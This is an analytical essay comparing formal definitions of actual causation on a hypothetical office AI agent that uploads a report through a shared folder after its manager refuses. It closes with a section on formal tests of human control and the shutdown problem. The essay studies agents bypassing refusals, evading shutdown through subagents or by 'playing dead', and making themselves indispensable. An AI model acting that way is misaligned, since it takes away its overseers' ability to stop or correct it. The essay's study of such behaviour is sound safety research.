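The verdict on the approval is stable as variables are added, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a larger model agrees with a smaller one about every intervention on the smaller model's variables. If a single event is a cause in the smaller model, its witness also works in the larger one, because the variables we hold fixed have the same actual values and changing the event still prevents the outcome. Under the modified definition, adding variables in this way can turn a non-cause into a cause but never the reverse, so relying on stability favours whoever has added the most variables.

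Models 1 and 2 are enough to determine whether a refusal would have kept the report from the client, and they don't misdescribe the office. Models 3 and 5 are for explaining how the report reached the client, and the verdict that the approval was a cause is relevant only to that explanation.

### Worlds that the equations rule out

The witness for the approval in model 3 is a situation in which the manager refuses, the agent has its plan and nothing happens. No context produces this situation, because under the equation for F an upload happens whenever there is a plan and no approval. Dyrkolbotn raises the same problem about Suzy and Billy. In the standard model, Billy never misses an intact bottle, so to show that Suzy's throw was a cause we have to suppose something impossible in the model.

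Every intervention overrides an equation or a background fact, so this objection can't be decisive by itself. Still, do(A=0) alone produces the refusal context, which could arise in the office on another day, whereas also holding F at 0 produces a situation that could arise only if something broke.

Dyrkolbotn gives the hard case of a contrarian who always votes the opposite way from someone else. The other person votes for the winning candidate, but if they had voted differently, the contrarian would have switched too and cancelled the change. Dyrkolbotn finds it unclear whether the other person's vote is a cause of the win, but accepts for the sake of argument the Halpern–Pearl verdict that it is. To reach that verdict, we have to suppose that the contrarian does not react when the other person's vote changes.

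Halpern and his co-authors handle far-fetched suppositions by adding information about what is normal. Halpern and Hitchcock (2018) show in *Graded Causation and Defaults* why the equations alone are not enough. In their example, two bodyguards want to look as though they have foiled a poisoning. The first puts an antidote in the victim's drink, and only then does the second add the poison. The victim survives. Most people, though not all, deny that the antidote caused the survival, because without it there would have been no poison. But if we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies. The office case with the fallback plan has the same equations, with the approval in place of the antidote and the upload in place of the absence of poison. If people judge two such cases differently, they must be using something besides the equations.

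### The normality ordering

A world, in Halpern and Hitchcock's sense, is an assignment of values to all the variables inside the model, and it need not obey the equations. They rank worlds by an ordering ⪰, where s ⪰ s′ means that s is at least as normal as s′. Some pairs of worlds may be incomparable, which is not the same as being equally normal. To the but-for clause they add one requirement:

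witness world ⪰ actual world

The witness world is the one we get by changing the candidate cause and holding the variables in W fixed. If this world is less normal than the actual world, or incomparable with it, it cannot show that the candidate was a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock add this requirement to the 2005 definition, and Halpern says it carries over unchanged to the modified definition.

The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who observed that when people imagine how an event could have gone differently, they change what was exceptional about it rather than what was routine. Halpern gives the example of a man who leaves work at 5:30 as usual, meets unusually bad traffic and gets home ten minutes late. We blame the traffic and not his failure to leave at 5:20.

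Halpern and Hitchcock compare worlds variable by variable. One world is more normal than another if it has a more typical value for at least one variable and a less typical value for none. If each world has a more typical value for some variable, the two are usually incomparable. When a variable depends on others, we should rank the ways it could depend on them as well as its values. For the second bodyguard, the most typical way is that he never adds poison, the next is that he adds it only after the antidote, and the least typical is that he adds it regardless. Removing the antidote while holding the poison fixed assumes the least typical of these, so it can't show that the antidote was a cause.

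"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Halpern and Hitchcock include both, along with the policies of institutions and the proper working of hearts and machines. They cite an experiment by Knobe and Fraser about a university department whose policy lets assistants, but not professors, take pens from the receptionist's desk. A professor and an assistant each take a pen, leaving none, and the receptionist can't write down an important message. On a scale from −3 to 3, people's agreement that the professor caused the problem averaged 2.2, against −1.2 for the assistant, although the problem depended equally on both. Professors in the department often took pens anyway, so the prohibition could matter even though they commonly broke it.

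### Usual for this agent, or right for any agent

In model 3, the approval has only one witness world, whether or not we also hold K fixed. Written in the order (A, K, F, E), the actual world is (1, 1, 0, 1) and the witness world is (0, 1, 0, 0). The verdict depends on whether the witness world is at least as normal as the actual world.

Suppose "normal" means usual for this agent, and the agent has used the folder after nearly every refusal. In the actual world the agent behaves as usual. In the witness world it has its plan, receives a refusal and does nothing, which is very unusual. If the manager approves at least as often as she refuses, the witness world is less normal than the actual one. If she refuses more often, her answer is more typical in the witness world but the agent's behaviour is less typical, so the two worlds are incomparable. In both cases the witness fails the requirement,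 so the approval is not a cause.

If "normal" means what agents ought to do, the relevant rule is that an agent must not carry out a refused action by another route. We can rank the possibilities as Halpern and Hitchcock do for the bodyguard. It is best if the agent never uploads, worse if it uploads after a refusal, and worst if it uploads whatever the answer. The witness world fits the best arrangement, because the agent accepts the refusal. In the actual world, the upload depends on the answer in the second way. The plan exists in both worlds, so it does not affect the comparison. If the manager was free to answer either way, the witness world is more normal than the actual one, and the approval is a cause.

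The two readings give opposite verdicts on the same approval. The second counts it as a cause only if the manager was free to withhold it. The report was correct and due, so if the firm's rules obliged her to approve it, she breaks a rule in the witness world that she follows in the actual world. The two worlds are then incomparable in normality, and the approval is not a cause on the second reading either.

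The verdict also depends on where we place the agent's fault. Halpern and Hitchcock assume that variables typically follow their equations unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, and a rule against bypassing refusals is such a reason. But we could instead place the fault in having the plan, and expect an agent with such a plan to use it. Then K = 1 is improper in both worlds, F breaks its equation only in the witness world, and the approval fails the normality requirement. The approval would still pass under the 2005 definition, which also allows a witness world where the agent has no plan and everything follows its equation. The modified definition doesn't allow that world, because the plan keeps its actual value whether or not we hold it fixed. The two definitions can therefore disagree about the approval once we consider normality, although they agree without it.

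In their 2011 paper, Halpern and Hitchcock worry that this gives the modeller too much freedom. Anyone can defeat a causal claim by ranking the actual world as more normal than every possible witness. They reply that people have to defend their rankings, as a lawyer would in court, and that psychology and law limit which rankings are reasonable.

What can count as normal when judging the approval depends on the purpose of the causal claim. Suppose one agent ignores nineteen refusals out of twenty and another ignores one in twenty, but both would have ignored a refusal this time. If "normal" means what agents ought to do, the approval is a cause of both agents' actions, because the rule against ignoring refusals is the same however often an agent breaks it. If "normal" means what is usual for the agent, the approval is a cause only of the second agent's action, provided that refusals are at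 least as common as approvals. This second definition reflects how well refusals generally work on an agent, but it still gives the wrong verdict on this occasion, because a refusal would have stopped neither agent.

What counts as usual also depends on the reference group. Halpern and Hitchcock mention work by Sytsma and colleagues on whether people judge normality by what is typical of an individual or of the population it belongs to. If most office agents accept refusals but this one does not, doing nothing after a refusal is normal for office agents in general but abnormal for this one.

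Normality does not reliably remove model 5's odd verdict either, that the manager's refusal is a cause of the report's arrival. That verdict relies on a world in which she approves but the agent neither emails nor uploads anything. If normal means statistically usual, the refusal is not a cause, because that world is unusual for an agent that sends whatever she approves. If normal means what agents ought to do, the refusal remains a cause, provided that approval permits the email without requiring it. In that case nobody in that world does anything wrong, whereas in the actual world the agent gets around a refusal.

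## Backup assassins and railway switches: cases with the same structure

Several well-known stories about poisonings and trains have the same equations as the office example. People have firmer opinions about these stories than about email approvals, but the opinions conflict. Philosophers report that most people call an assassin with a backup a cause of the victim's death, but deny that flipping a railway switch caused a train to arrive.

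### One set of equations, three stories

In Hitchcock's example of early preemption, Assassin poisons Victim's coffee, and Victim drinks it and dies. If Assassin had not poisoned the coffee, a second killer, Backup, would have. Let A = 1 if Assassin poisons the coffee, B = 1 if Backup does and D = 1 if Victim dies:

B = ¬A

D = A ∨ B

These equations also describe the office whenever K = 1. Assassin's poisoning corresponds to the approval, Backup's to the upload, and the death to the report's arrival. A variable for whether Backup is standing by would correspond to the fallback plan. Halpern and Hitchcock say that Backup's presence should not count as a cause of the death, and under the modified definition the plan is likewise not a cause of the report's arrival.

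The railway switch comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. An engineer flips a switch, which sends an approaching train down the left-hand track instead of the right-hand one. The tracks join again further on, so the train reaches its destination either way. Let S = 1 if she flips the switch, L = 1 if the train takes the left track, R = 1 if it takes the right track and T = 1 if it arrives:

L = S

R = ¬S

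T = L ∨ R

These are the equations of model 5 with K set to 1, where C recorded that the agent sent the email. The left track corresponds to the email and the right track to the upload. If we leave out L, we get R = ¬S and T = S ∨ R, which are the equations of Assassin with different variable names. L doesn't mark a real difference between the stories, because we could add a similar variable to Assassin for whether the poison is in the cup.

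In the antidote story, the second bodyguard adds poison only after the first has added an antidote. The story has the same equations as Assassin, with the absence of poison in place of Backup's poisoning.

With these variables, the modified definition has to count the poisoning, the flip and the antidote all as causes, because we may hold fixed that Backup did nothing, that the right-hand track stayed empty and that there was poison in the cup. Most people accept this verdict for Assassin but reject it for the switch and, with more dissent, for the antidote. Halpern admitted in 2008 that the earlier Halpern–Pearl definition gave wrong answers in cases whose equations matched those of cases it got right, and he added normality to fix this.

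The verdict on the switch also depends on which variables the model includes. In one model Halpern discusses in 2015, two variables represent whether each track is blocked, and both tracks are clear. If we hold those facts fixed and undo the flip, the train arrives on the other track, so the flip is not a cause by itself.

We can make the same change to the office example by replacing F with G, which is 1 if the shared folder is working, so that E = A ∨ (K ∧ G). If we hold K and G at 1 and set A to 0, the client still gets the report. The approval is then only part of a cause, which also includes either the plan or the working folder. So the approval is a cause by itself if we hold fixed that the agent did not upload the report, but not if we hold fixed only that the agent could have uploaded it.

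### What would happen by default

Hitchcock explains the conflicting judgements by distinguishing a variable's default value, which is what we would expect if nothing intervened, from its other values, which he calls deviant. Leaving the coffee alone is a default, and poisoning it is deviant. All the paths from a candidate cause to an outcome form a network, which Hitchcock calls self-contained if each later variable takes its default value whenever the variables in the network that feed into it take theirs. He argues that people's judgements follow the but-for test when the network is self-contained.

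The antidote's network is self-contained, because without the antidote there is no poison and Victim stays alive. Victim would have survived either way, so the antidote is not a cause of Victim's survival. Assassin's network is not self-contained, because Backup poisons the coffee if Assassin does nothing. Hitchcock's principle therefore does not apply to Assassin's case, and deciding it takes a more complicated theory, such as Halpern and Pearl's.

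Hitchcock uses only poisonings as examples, but his principle also applies to the switch. By default, a moving train stays on its track and arrives. This is what happens if the engineer does nothing, so the network is self-contained. The arrival doesn't depend on the flip, so the flip is not a cause.

To apply the principle to the approval, we must decide what the agent does by default. One of Hitchcock's rules of thumb is that temporary actions are deviant. If uploading after a refusal is deviant, the office case is like the assassin story, and the principle doesn't settle whether the approval is a cause. But Hitchcock also lets defaults vary with the level of analysis. An engineer might see this agent as already on course to deliver the report by any available route. On that view, uploading after a refusal is like the train staying on its track, and the approval is not a cause.

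Hitchcock doesn't claim that his principle settles everything. He suspects that our judgements about particular causes rest on several conflicting considerations rather than a single coherent concept.

### Why CP-logic denies that Assassin was a cause

*Counterfactual dependency and actual causation in CP-logic and structural models* (Beckers and Vennekens, 2012) argues that people are right about the switch but wrong about the assassin. Its definition uses CP-logic, a language in which a model is a set of causal laws, such as "if the manager refuses and the agent has a fallback plan, the agent uploads the report". A law can have a probability. The variables start false and become true as the laws take effect, so a CP-logic model records the order of events, which structural equations leave out.

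Beckers and Vennekens still ask whether the outcome would have occurred without the candidate cause. They propose two principles for choosing the possible worlds in which to ask this:

- We may use only what the model and the story explicitly tell us about the actual world.
- We remove the candidate cause as if by a miracle, and its absence must explain every other difference from what actually happened.

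The witness for the approval breaks the second of these principles, because the manager's refusal can't explain why the agent doesn't upload the report.

To apply the CP-logic definition, we find the moment when the outcome first occurred and check whether each law had taken effect by then, or still could have. A law that had taken effect stays in the model, with the same effect. We delete a law that had not taken effect but still could have. It could have operated even with the candidate cause present, so the candidate's absence would not explain why it operated. We keep a law that could no longer take effect, because the candidate cause may have disabled it. Finally, we remove the candidate cause. If the outcome now has any chance of not occurring, the candidate was a cause.

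When Victim dies, the law "if Assassin does not poison the coffee, Backup does" can no longer take effect, because Assassin has already poisoned it. We therefore keep that law. Without Assassin's poison, Backup is certain to act and Victim to die, so Assassin is not a cause of the death. The approval disables the law for the upload in the same way. Without the approval, the upload is certain and the client still gets the report, so the approval is not a cause either. The same reasoning rules out the switch as a cause. The antidote is not a cause because, without it, the second bodyguard never adds the poison.

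In late preemption, by contrast, even the CP-logic definition can count an approval as a cause when the report would have arrived after a refusal. Suppose the agent starts a slow upload when it asks for approval and lets it run whatever the manager answers. When the email arrives, the upload could still deliver the report, so we delete the law for the upload. With that law deleted, the client gets nothing without the approval, so the approval is a cause. The manager still has no more control over whether the report arrives than she had before.

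### Tracks and backups that might fail

Halpern and Pearl had already defended their verdict on the switch in 2005, in a passage that Beckers and Vennekens quote. They agreed that flipping the switch is not a cause if everything works as specified, but they thought causal models "earn their value in abnormal circumstances", such as a broken track. If we give each track its own equation, we should bear in mind that either track might fail, and then it isn't so odd to call the switch's position a cause of the arrival.

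Beckers and Vennekens reply that this requires an unnecessarily distant world, in which the train doesn't take the left track and the right track fails as well. If tracks sometimes break down, the law for the right track should have a probability below 1 in the model. Without the flip, the train would then have some chance of not arriving, so CP-logic would also count the flip as a cause.

They make the same concession about Assassin. A realistic model would give Backup at least a small chance of failing, and in that model Assassin is a cause of the death. They think people who call Assassin a cause often assume such a chance without noticing, although the story says Backup would have succeeded. That assumption breaks the principle of using only what the story tells us. They suggest that the possibility of failure comes to mind more easily with Backup because we trust railway tracks more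 than we trust people's actions.

This explains the judgement about Assassin but makes the one about the switch harder to explain. Everyone knows that real tracks can fail, yet most people still deny that the flip caused the arrival. If the realistic model is right, the flip is a cause under CP-logic, as it is under the modified definition, contrary to what most people judge.

In the approval case, let p be the probability that, after a refusal, the agent uploads the report and the client gets it. Without the approval, the client gets nothing with probability 1 − p, and CP-logic counts the approval as a cause whenever 1 − p is above zero. The approval is therefore a cause both when only 1 refusal in 100 would have stopped the agent (1 − p = 0.01) and when every refusal would have (1 − p = 1).

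We also have to decide what the probability p refers to. If the folder was working that morning and the agent was certain to use it, p was 1 on that occasion, even if folders often fail. Someone who uses a lower figure because she doesn't know whether the folder was working is describing her own uncertainty, not what a refusal would have done.

### Barcelona's title and the doctor's injection

Beckers and Vennekens also think that moral judgement affects what people call a cause. They compare two drunk drivers who each run a red light while a child is crossing the street. One child jumps clear and the other dies. We judge the driver who killed a child far more harshly, although both did the same thing. By contrast, if two people each take a train an hour earlier than necessary to catch the same flight, and one misses it because his train is delayed by two hours, we don't think he planned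 any worse than the other.

Beckers and Vennekens call the attitude we take to the passengers instrumental and the attitude we take to the drivers evaluative. They believe that both are at work in judgements about causes, and they illustrate this with two examples that they call formally identical:

- Barcelona are four points ahead with one match left. They win it, gain three points and become champions, as they would have done if they had lost.
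- A doctor gives a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who was certain to die within three months.

Beckers and Vennekens expect most people to say that the win did not cause Barcelona to become champions, because the title was already certain. The injection clearly caused the patient to die when he did, but they think people will disagree about whether it caused him to die within the three months. They attribute the difference to the ethical content of the second case. They think a formal definition should give consistent instrumental answers, because its main purpose is to improve our factual knowledge.

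The two examples are less alike than this argument requires. Barcelona's win and their lead were each enough for the title, so the natural equation is "title = win ∨ lead", which matches model 2 of the office example. Under the modified definition, published three years later, the win is only part of a cause. For the win to be a cause on its own, we would need a variable for winning the title on the lead alone, and nothing in a football season corresponds to that variable as clearly as an upload corresponds to F.

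We can use the same equations for the injection case as for the office case if we include a variable for death from the illness, but the illness is already under way when the doctor acts. It is more like a slow upload than a fallback plan that hasn't started. If the CP-logic law is simply "the illness kills the patient", that law could still have taken effect at the moment of death, so we delete it and the injection is a cause of death within the three months. If we specify in the law that the illness kills only a patient who has had no injection, the injection is not a cause. So people may disagree about this case less over ethics than over whether the illness is a separate process.

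Moral feeling also can't explain why people call preempting events causes when little is at stake. In Strevens's example, a prince breaks a jar while someone else stands ready to break it, and few people would call that a grave wrong. Rosenberg and Glymour do agree, however, that causal judgements about law and everyday life are "confounded with moral sensibilities", and they think formal definitions work more smoothly for machines.

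If the fallback is certain to work and hasn't started, the CP-logic verdict on the approval correctly answers the practical question of whether a refusal would have kept the report from the client.

### Producing an outcome and making a difference to it

Hall argued in 2004 that there are two concepts of causation, which *Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) summarizes as dependence and production. The but-for test checks for dependence. An event produces an outcome if its influence passes to the outcome through a chain of intermediate events.

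The approval produced the report's arrival by leading the agent to send the email that delivered the report, but the arrival did not depend on the approval. The unused fallback plan neither produced the arrival nor made a difference to it. On Hall's view, then, people who call the approval a cause and people who deny it may both be right, because they are using different concepts of causation.

Production is less helpful with the switch. The flip sent the train down the left-hand track to its destination, so a chain of events connects the flip to the arrival. Lee and Bareinboim deny that this is production, because the switch only selects a route and does no more to bring about the arrival in one position than in the other. But this argument requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the switch had not been flipped.

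The philosopher Carolina Sartorio turned this kind of comparison into a principle in *Causes as Difference-Makers* (2005). Under this principle, if an event caused an outcome, its absence would not have caused that outcome had the event not occurred.

Flipping the switch fails this test if we treat the switch's two positions alike. If flipping it caused the arrival, then leaving it alone would have caused the arrival too, so neither is a cause. Assassin's poisoning of the coffee seems to pass, because if he had held back, most of us would say that Backup killed Victim, and it would be strange to add that Assassin's restraint did too.

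Whether the approval satisfies Sartorio's principle depends on whether we would also call a refusal a cause of the report's arrival. In model 3 the refusal would not have been a cause, so the approval can be one. In model 5 the refusal would have been a cause, so the principle rules out the approval, although the modified definition accepts both. Model 5 seems closer to what we would ordinarily say, because the agent would have uploaded the report in response to the refusal. But one could hold that the agent's decision to get around the refusal, not the refusal itself, would have caused the report to arrive. The approval would then satisfy the principle, as Assassin does.

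### Newer definitions

Several definitions published since 2015 try to count preempting events as causes without also counting switches as causes. Lee and Bareinboim say that no earlier definition based only on structural equations succeeds.

In *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation*, Beckers and Vennekens define actual causation in terms of dependence and production. As Lee and Bareinboim present the definition, an event is a cause only if it contributes to the outcome through a chain of sufficient conditions and its alternative does not. This rules out switches, but also preempting events, because the backup produces the outcome when the preempting event is absent. A definition that Beckers proposed in 2021 excludes a candidate only if its alternative leads to the outcome along the same path, so it counts both preempting events and switches as causes.

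The table shows the verdicts when the backup's readiness is a background fact. In "Suzy's throw", a case of late preemption, Suzy's rock hits the bottle just before Billy's would have.

| Definition | Assassin's poisoning | Flipping the switch | Suzy's throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern's modified definition | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| *A Principled Approach* | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
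| Beckers's 2021 definition | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Lee and Bareinboim | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause |

*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) argues for another definition. It disagrees with the modified definition on only one of Halpern's examples, where Halpern accepts that his own verdict is wrong. The agreement on the other examples only weakly supports the verdict on the approval, because they include the switch and the antidote, where most people disagree with Halpern.

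Andreas and Günther (2022) argue that definitions like Halpern's fail systematically because the method that solves preemption gives the wrong answer about switches. On their analysis, one event causes another only if both occur and we can still infer the second from the first after setting aside the information that the second occurred. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, they name the analysis after the Greek word for suspending judgement.

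This requirement suggests a difference between the switch and the office. In the switch model, the equations alone guarantee that the train arrives, so we would still know that it arrives however many facts we forgot. In the office, the equations guarantee that the client gets the report only if we also know that the manager approved or that the agent has a plan. If we forget both facts, we no longer know whether the client gets the report, but we would know again if we learned of the approval. The approval therefore meets the requirement, but so does the fallback plan, because learning of the plan would also be enough. The requirement is only a necessary condition, and a complete analysis needs something more to exclude the plan.

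Lee and Bareinboim instead let us fix only variables that changing the candidate cause would not have affected, though we may fix them at any value. With those variables fixed, changing the candidate must prevent the outcome, and no smaller set of changes may be enough. On at least one path from the candidate to the outcome, every intermediate event must also be a cause. The alternative to the candidate must not pass the same tests in the world where that alternative occurs.

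This definition doesn't count Assassin as a cause. Backup's action changes when Assassin's does, so we may not hold it fixed, and Victim dies either way. Lee and Bareinboim accept this result and say that early preemption has the structure of a switch. Suzy's throw does count as a cause, because Billy throws whether or not she does, so we may suppose that he didn't.

But the office model also has a variable, K, for the fallback plan, and the approval doesn't affect it. We may therefore set K to 0 along with A. Then F = 0 and E = 0, so the client gets nothing, and neither change would have been enough alone. A feeds directly into E, so there is no intermediate event to check. If the human had refused, the refusal would not be a cause of the report reaching the client, because changing it to an approval would still get the report there, whatever the value of K. Under this definition, the approval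 is a cause if K is a variable, but not if the plan is a background fact.

The same addition makes the flip a cause. If G = 1 when the right-hand track is usable, then R = G ∧ ¬S and T = S ∨ R, the same equations as in the office case. To keep the usual judgements about both stories, an analyst would have to include a variable for whether Backup is ready but omit one for whether the track is usable.

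Lee and Bareinboim also suggest a way to count Assassin as a cause without such a variable. They borrow the legal doctrine of *novus actus interveniens*, on which a voluntary act by someone else breaks the causal chain. The analyst declares Backup's choice voluntary, cuts its dependence on what Assassin does, and fixes it at its actual value. Backup would then do nothing even if Assassin didn't poison Victim, so Victim would live, which makes Assassin a cause of the death. The railway case involves no voluntary choice by the track, so the verdict on the switch doesn't change. The approval is a cause if the analyst declares the agent's upload a voluntary act. If she treats the upload as an automatic response to a refusal and leaves the plan in the background, the approval is not a cause, and neither is the flip of the switch.

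## What formal tests of human control say about the same case

In work on the shutdown problem, AI safety researchers have formally defined what it takes for a human to control an AI system. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that stops when a human tells it to, leaves the human free to decide whether to give that instruction, and otherwise does its job well.

### A refusal as a request to shut down

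In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) give a causal model of the shutdown problem in which an AI system decides once before a human speaks and once afterwards. At least five variables form a chain, D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U, and each has a counterpart in the office.

| Variable | In the shutdown problem | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| D₁ | What the system does before the human speaks | Asking for approval, keeping a fallback plan |
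| H | 0 if the human asks for shutdown, 1 if not | A: 0 for a refusal, 1 for an approval |
| D₂ | What the system does next | Emailing, uploading or doing nothing |
| S | 0 if the system and any subagents have shut down | E: 0 if the client gets nothing |
| U | How good the result is for the human | How good the result is for the manager |

Carey and Everitt's own example is a chatbot that tries to keep people talking for as long as possible. When a user asks it to stop, it can open a new chat window and carry on, much as the office agent turns to the folder.

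The definitions apply to the manager's refusal of one delivery, even though a shutdown request is meant to stop the whole system, because they need only a yes-or-no instruction and a yes-or-no result. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) states the problem more generally, for any request to stop and for whatever circumstances we care about.

The model separates the decision D₂ from the result S because an agent may decide to stop but fail to do so. For example, it might earlier have created a subagent that carries on without it. In the office case, an automatic upload that the agent couldn't cancel would have the same effect.

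### Refusals that never came

Carey and Everitt define obedience as

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

If we intervene to make the human ask for shutdown, the system is certain to shut down. The probability covers every situation that could arise, including those in which the human would not in fact have asked. They also define a weaker property, obedience on distribution:

P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0

This rules out only situations in which the human really does ask for shutdown and the system keeps going.

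Suppose the manager approves every request, and the agent always has its fallback plan and a working folder. Obedience on distribution, the weaker test, requires that P(E = 1, A = 0) = 0. The manager never refuses, so P(A = 0) = 0 and the agent passes. Obedience, the stronger test, requires that P(E = 0 | do(A = 0)) = 1. Under do(A = 0) the agent uploads the report every time, so this probability is 0 and the agent fails.

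The agent passes only because its manager never refuses, since every agent is obedient on distribution under such a manager. Using the conditional probability P(E = 0 | A = 0) wouldn't help, because it is undefined when refusals have probability zero. An obedient agent, however, is always obedient on distribution. When the manager does refuse, A is already 0, so setting it to 0 changes nothing. An agent that stops under every such intervention therefore also stops after every real refusal.

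Carey and Everitt compare two ways of removing an agent's motive to influence the human's request. Utility indifference gives the agent a compensating reward when the human asks for shutdown. The agent then makes its early decisions as though no shutdown request could come, so it may create subagents that it can't stop later. Carey and Everitt prove only that this method gives obedience on distribution, and their proof assumes, among other things, that every instruction has some chance of occurring. A manager who always approves violates that assumption. Causal indifference scores the agent on its task under do(H = 1) and on shutting down under do(H = 0), and it gives full obedience under other assumptions.

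To see why the intervention helps, suppose training penalizes the agent by k whenever the client gets a report after a refusal. If we average the penalty over the manager's real answers, an agent whose fallback plan is certain to work expects to lose k × P(A = 0). If she always approves, the expected loss is zero, so the agent has no reason to drop its plan. If we score the agent under do(A = 0), it loses k by keeping the plan, however rarely she refuses. It loses nothing under do(A = 1) by dropping the plan, because the email arrives anyway.

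We also have to choose when to check the result, because the agent could accept a refusal at 10:00 and upload the report at 17:00. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, use a weaker standard, under which an agent may resist shutdown for a while if it shuts down later. They study whether an agent that meets this standard in one setting still meets it in a slightly different one. They prove that it does for agents that do nearly as well as possible at a known goal, unless the new setting lets the agent "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but which it can leave. An office agent that acknowledges a refusal and uploads the report that evening would be doing something similar.

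### When the manager changes her mind

Obedience doesn't help a manager who approves a bad report. Carey and Everitt therefore add two more conditions, vigilance and caution.

A human is vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she should expect a worse result from letting the system continue than from stopping it. She still counts as vigilant if she also requests shutdown when she doesn't need to. The agent has to ensure her vigilance, so it must not deceive her into letting it continue.

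An agent is cautious if stopping it leaves the human, on average, no worse off than at some neutral level, which Carey and Everitt set at 0. Without this condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, the office agent could promise the client a report by noon before asking the manager, so that refusing would harm the manager.

Carey and Everitt call an agent that meets all three conditions shutdown instructable, and they prove that its human ends up at or above the neutral level of 0 on average. When going on looks worse than stopping, the vigilant human refuses and the obedient agent stops. Otherwise, she can expect going on to be at least as good as stopping. On average, she therefore does at least as well as if the agent always stopped, and caution ensures that always stopping would leave her at or above the neutral level.

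This proof uses obedience only where the human actually asks for shutdown, so obedience on distribution is enough. If every report is good and a missing report leaves the manager at the neutral level, then the agent with the sure fallback and the always-approving manager meets the weaker form of the conditions, and the manager benefits from having the agent. But she has no protection if the reports get worse or her wishes change.

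Carey and Everitt call this kind of protection non-obstruction, a term from Alexander Turner. They consider changes to what the human wants and how she responds. A policy, the agent's rule for making decisions, is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if, after each one, the human does at least as well as she would if the agent were off.

Suppose the manager finds a serious error in this month's report. She now values its arrival at −10 and its absence at 0, and she refuses. If the agent has its fallback plan, the report arrives and she gets −10, which is worse than the 0 she would get with the agent off, so the plan is obstructive. If the agent has no plan, she gets 0 whether the agent is on or off, so it has not obstructed her. The second result requires the wording "at least as well". The 2023 paper's formula uses a strict inequality, which *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*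 (Carey, 2024) replaces with ≥.

Carey and Everitt prove in Theorem 14 that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for all changes that preserve vigilance, meaning changes after which the human is still vigilant wherever she was before. To show that a disobedient agent obstructs someone, they pick a situation in which it would ignore a request, have the human make that request, and give her a large loss if the agent carries on. This change preserves vigilance because a human who asks for shutdown always counts as vigilant. The example of the faulty report uses the same construction.

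The restriction exists because humans can also fail. If the manager no longer wanted the report sent but approved it without looking, even an obedient agent would send it and leave her worse off, and it would be unfair to call that agent obstructive. But the restriction also means that the theorem's guarantee does not cover a manager who stops reading the reports after a hundred good ones.

An agent could also protect its human without listening to her. Carey and Everitt call a system shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever the human should expect a better result from stopping. In the chatbot example, one policy manipulates the user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite of what the user says. It stops in the same cases as a policy that leaves the user alone and obeys, and it is equally good for the user. But if the user comes to care about being obeyed for its own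 sake, the inverting policy goes against that wish every time.

The office agent is shutdown aligned as long as its reports are good. Its defenders could say that it corrects a manager's mistake when the manager refuses a report that is correct and due, but this defence requires the agent to know that the refusal was a mistake. Carey and Everitt consider a cautious agent that is suitably uncertain about what the human wants, can reliably stop and doesn't stop every time. They prove that such an agent can be shutdown aligned only if it ensures vigilance and follows the human's requests.

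Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that being open to correction and being beneficial are logically independent. An agent can respond to every instruction and still do net harm, for instance if its human gives bad ones. It can also ignore its human and do good on balance, as the office agent does when it uploads a good report after the manager refuses. Good results are therefore weak evidence that the manager is in control.

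### How often a refusal would have worked

Real agents may get around some refusals and accept others. Let q be the probability that, after a refusal, the agent carries out the action anyway and the client gets the report. This is the probability p in the CP-logic example. Carey and Everitt assume that an agent's decision rules are deterministic, so in their framework q has to come from background facts. We can suppose that the agent has a fallback plan on a fraction q of days, whatever the manager answers, and that both routes always work when the agent uses them.

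After an approval, the client is certain to get the report. After a refusal, the client gets it exactly when K = 1. The manager's effect on the action is therefore

P(E = 1 | do(A = 1)) − P(E = 1 | do(A = 0)) = 1 − q

The last column of the table gives the share of all requests that she refuses and the agent carries out anyway. Assuming she approves 95% of requests, this share is P(E = 1, A = 0) = 0.05q.

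| q | Manager's effect, 1 − q | Modified definition, with F in the model | CP-logic | Obedience | Refused but done anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Cause | Cause | Passes | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Cause | Cause | Fails | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Cause | Cause | Fails | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0 | Cause | Not a cause | Fails | 5% |

Under the modified definition, the approval is a cause whether or not there is a fallback plan, so it is a cause in every row. When q = 0.9, nine in ten approvals are causes only because the definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the fallback upload was not used.

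The CP-logic verdict changes only at q = 1, where a refusal has no chance of working. The obedience verdict changes at the other end of the scale, at q = 0, because even one bypassed refusal in ten is enough to fail the test. Each of these verdicts is the same at q = 0.1 as at q = 0.9, although a refusal is nine times as likely to work at q = 0.1.

The final column can mislead in a different way. When q = 1, the agent ignores every refusal, yet a firm that counted violations per request would report that 95% of requests involved no violation. If the manager approved everything, the violation rate would be 0% in every row.

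Actual causation concerns one run, such as the delivery at 10:01 on a particular day. Control in Carey and Everitt's sense is a property of the agent's policy across all the runs that might arise, so a fact about one run can't settle whether the manager has control. If she approves on a morning when the agent has no fallback plan, her refusal would have worked that time, whatever the agent usually does. But obedience requires that a refusal would work on every occasion with some chance of arising.

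Carey and Everitt defend this strictness by arguing that, with any lapse, some possible human suffers a loss because she couldn't stop the agent. Thorstad's version allows a more selective standard. We could require q = 0 only where bypassing a refusal would do serious harm, and tolerate a higher q for routine reports.

The value of q may also vary between those circumstances. Thorstad argues that resistance to shutdown in some situations doesn't show that an agent would resist when its actions would lead to catastrophe, since catastrophe might defeat other goals it has, such as human welfare. So if an agent bypasses refusals over harmless reports, we can't infer whether it would bypass a refusal to let it delete the client's files.

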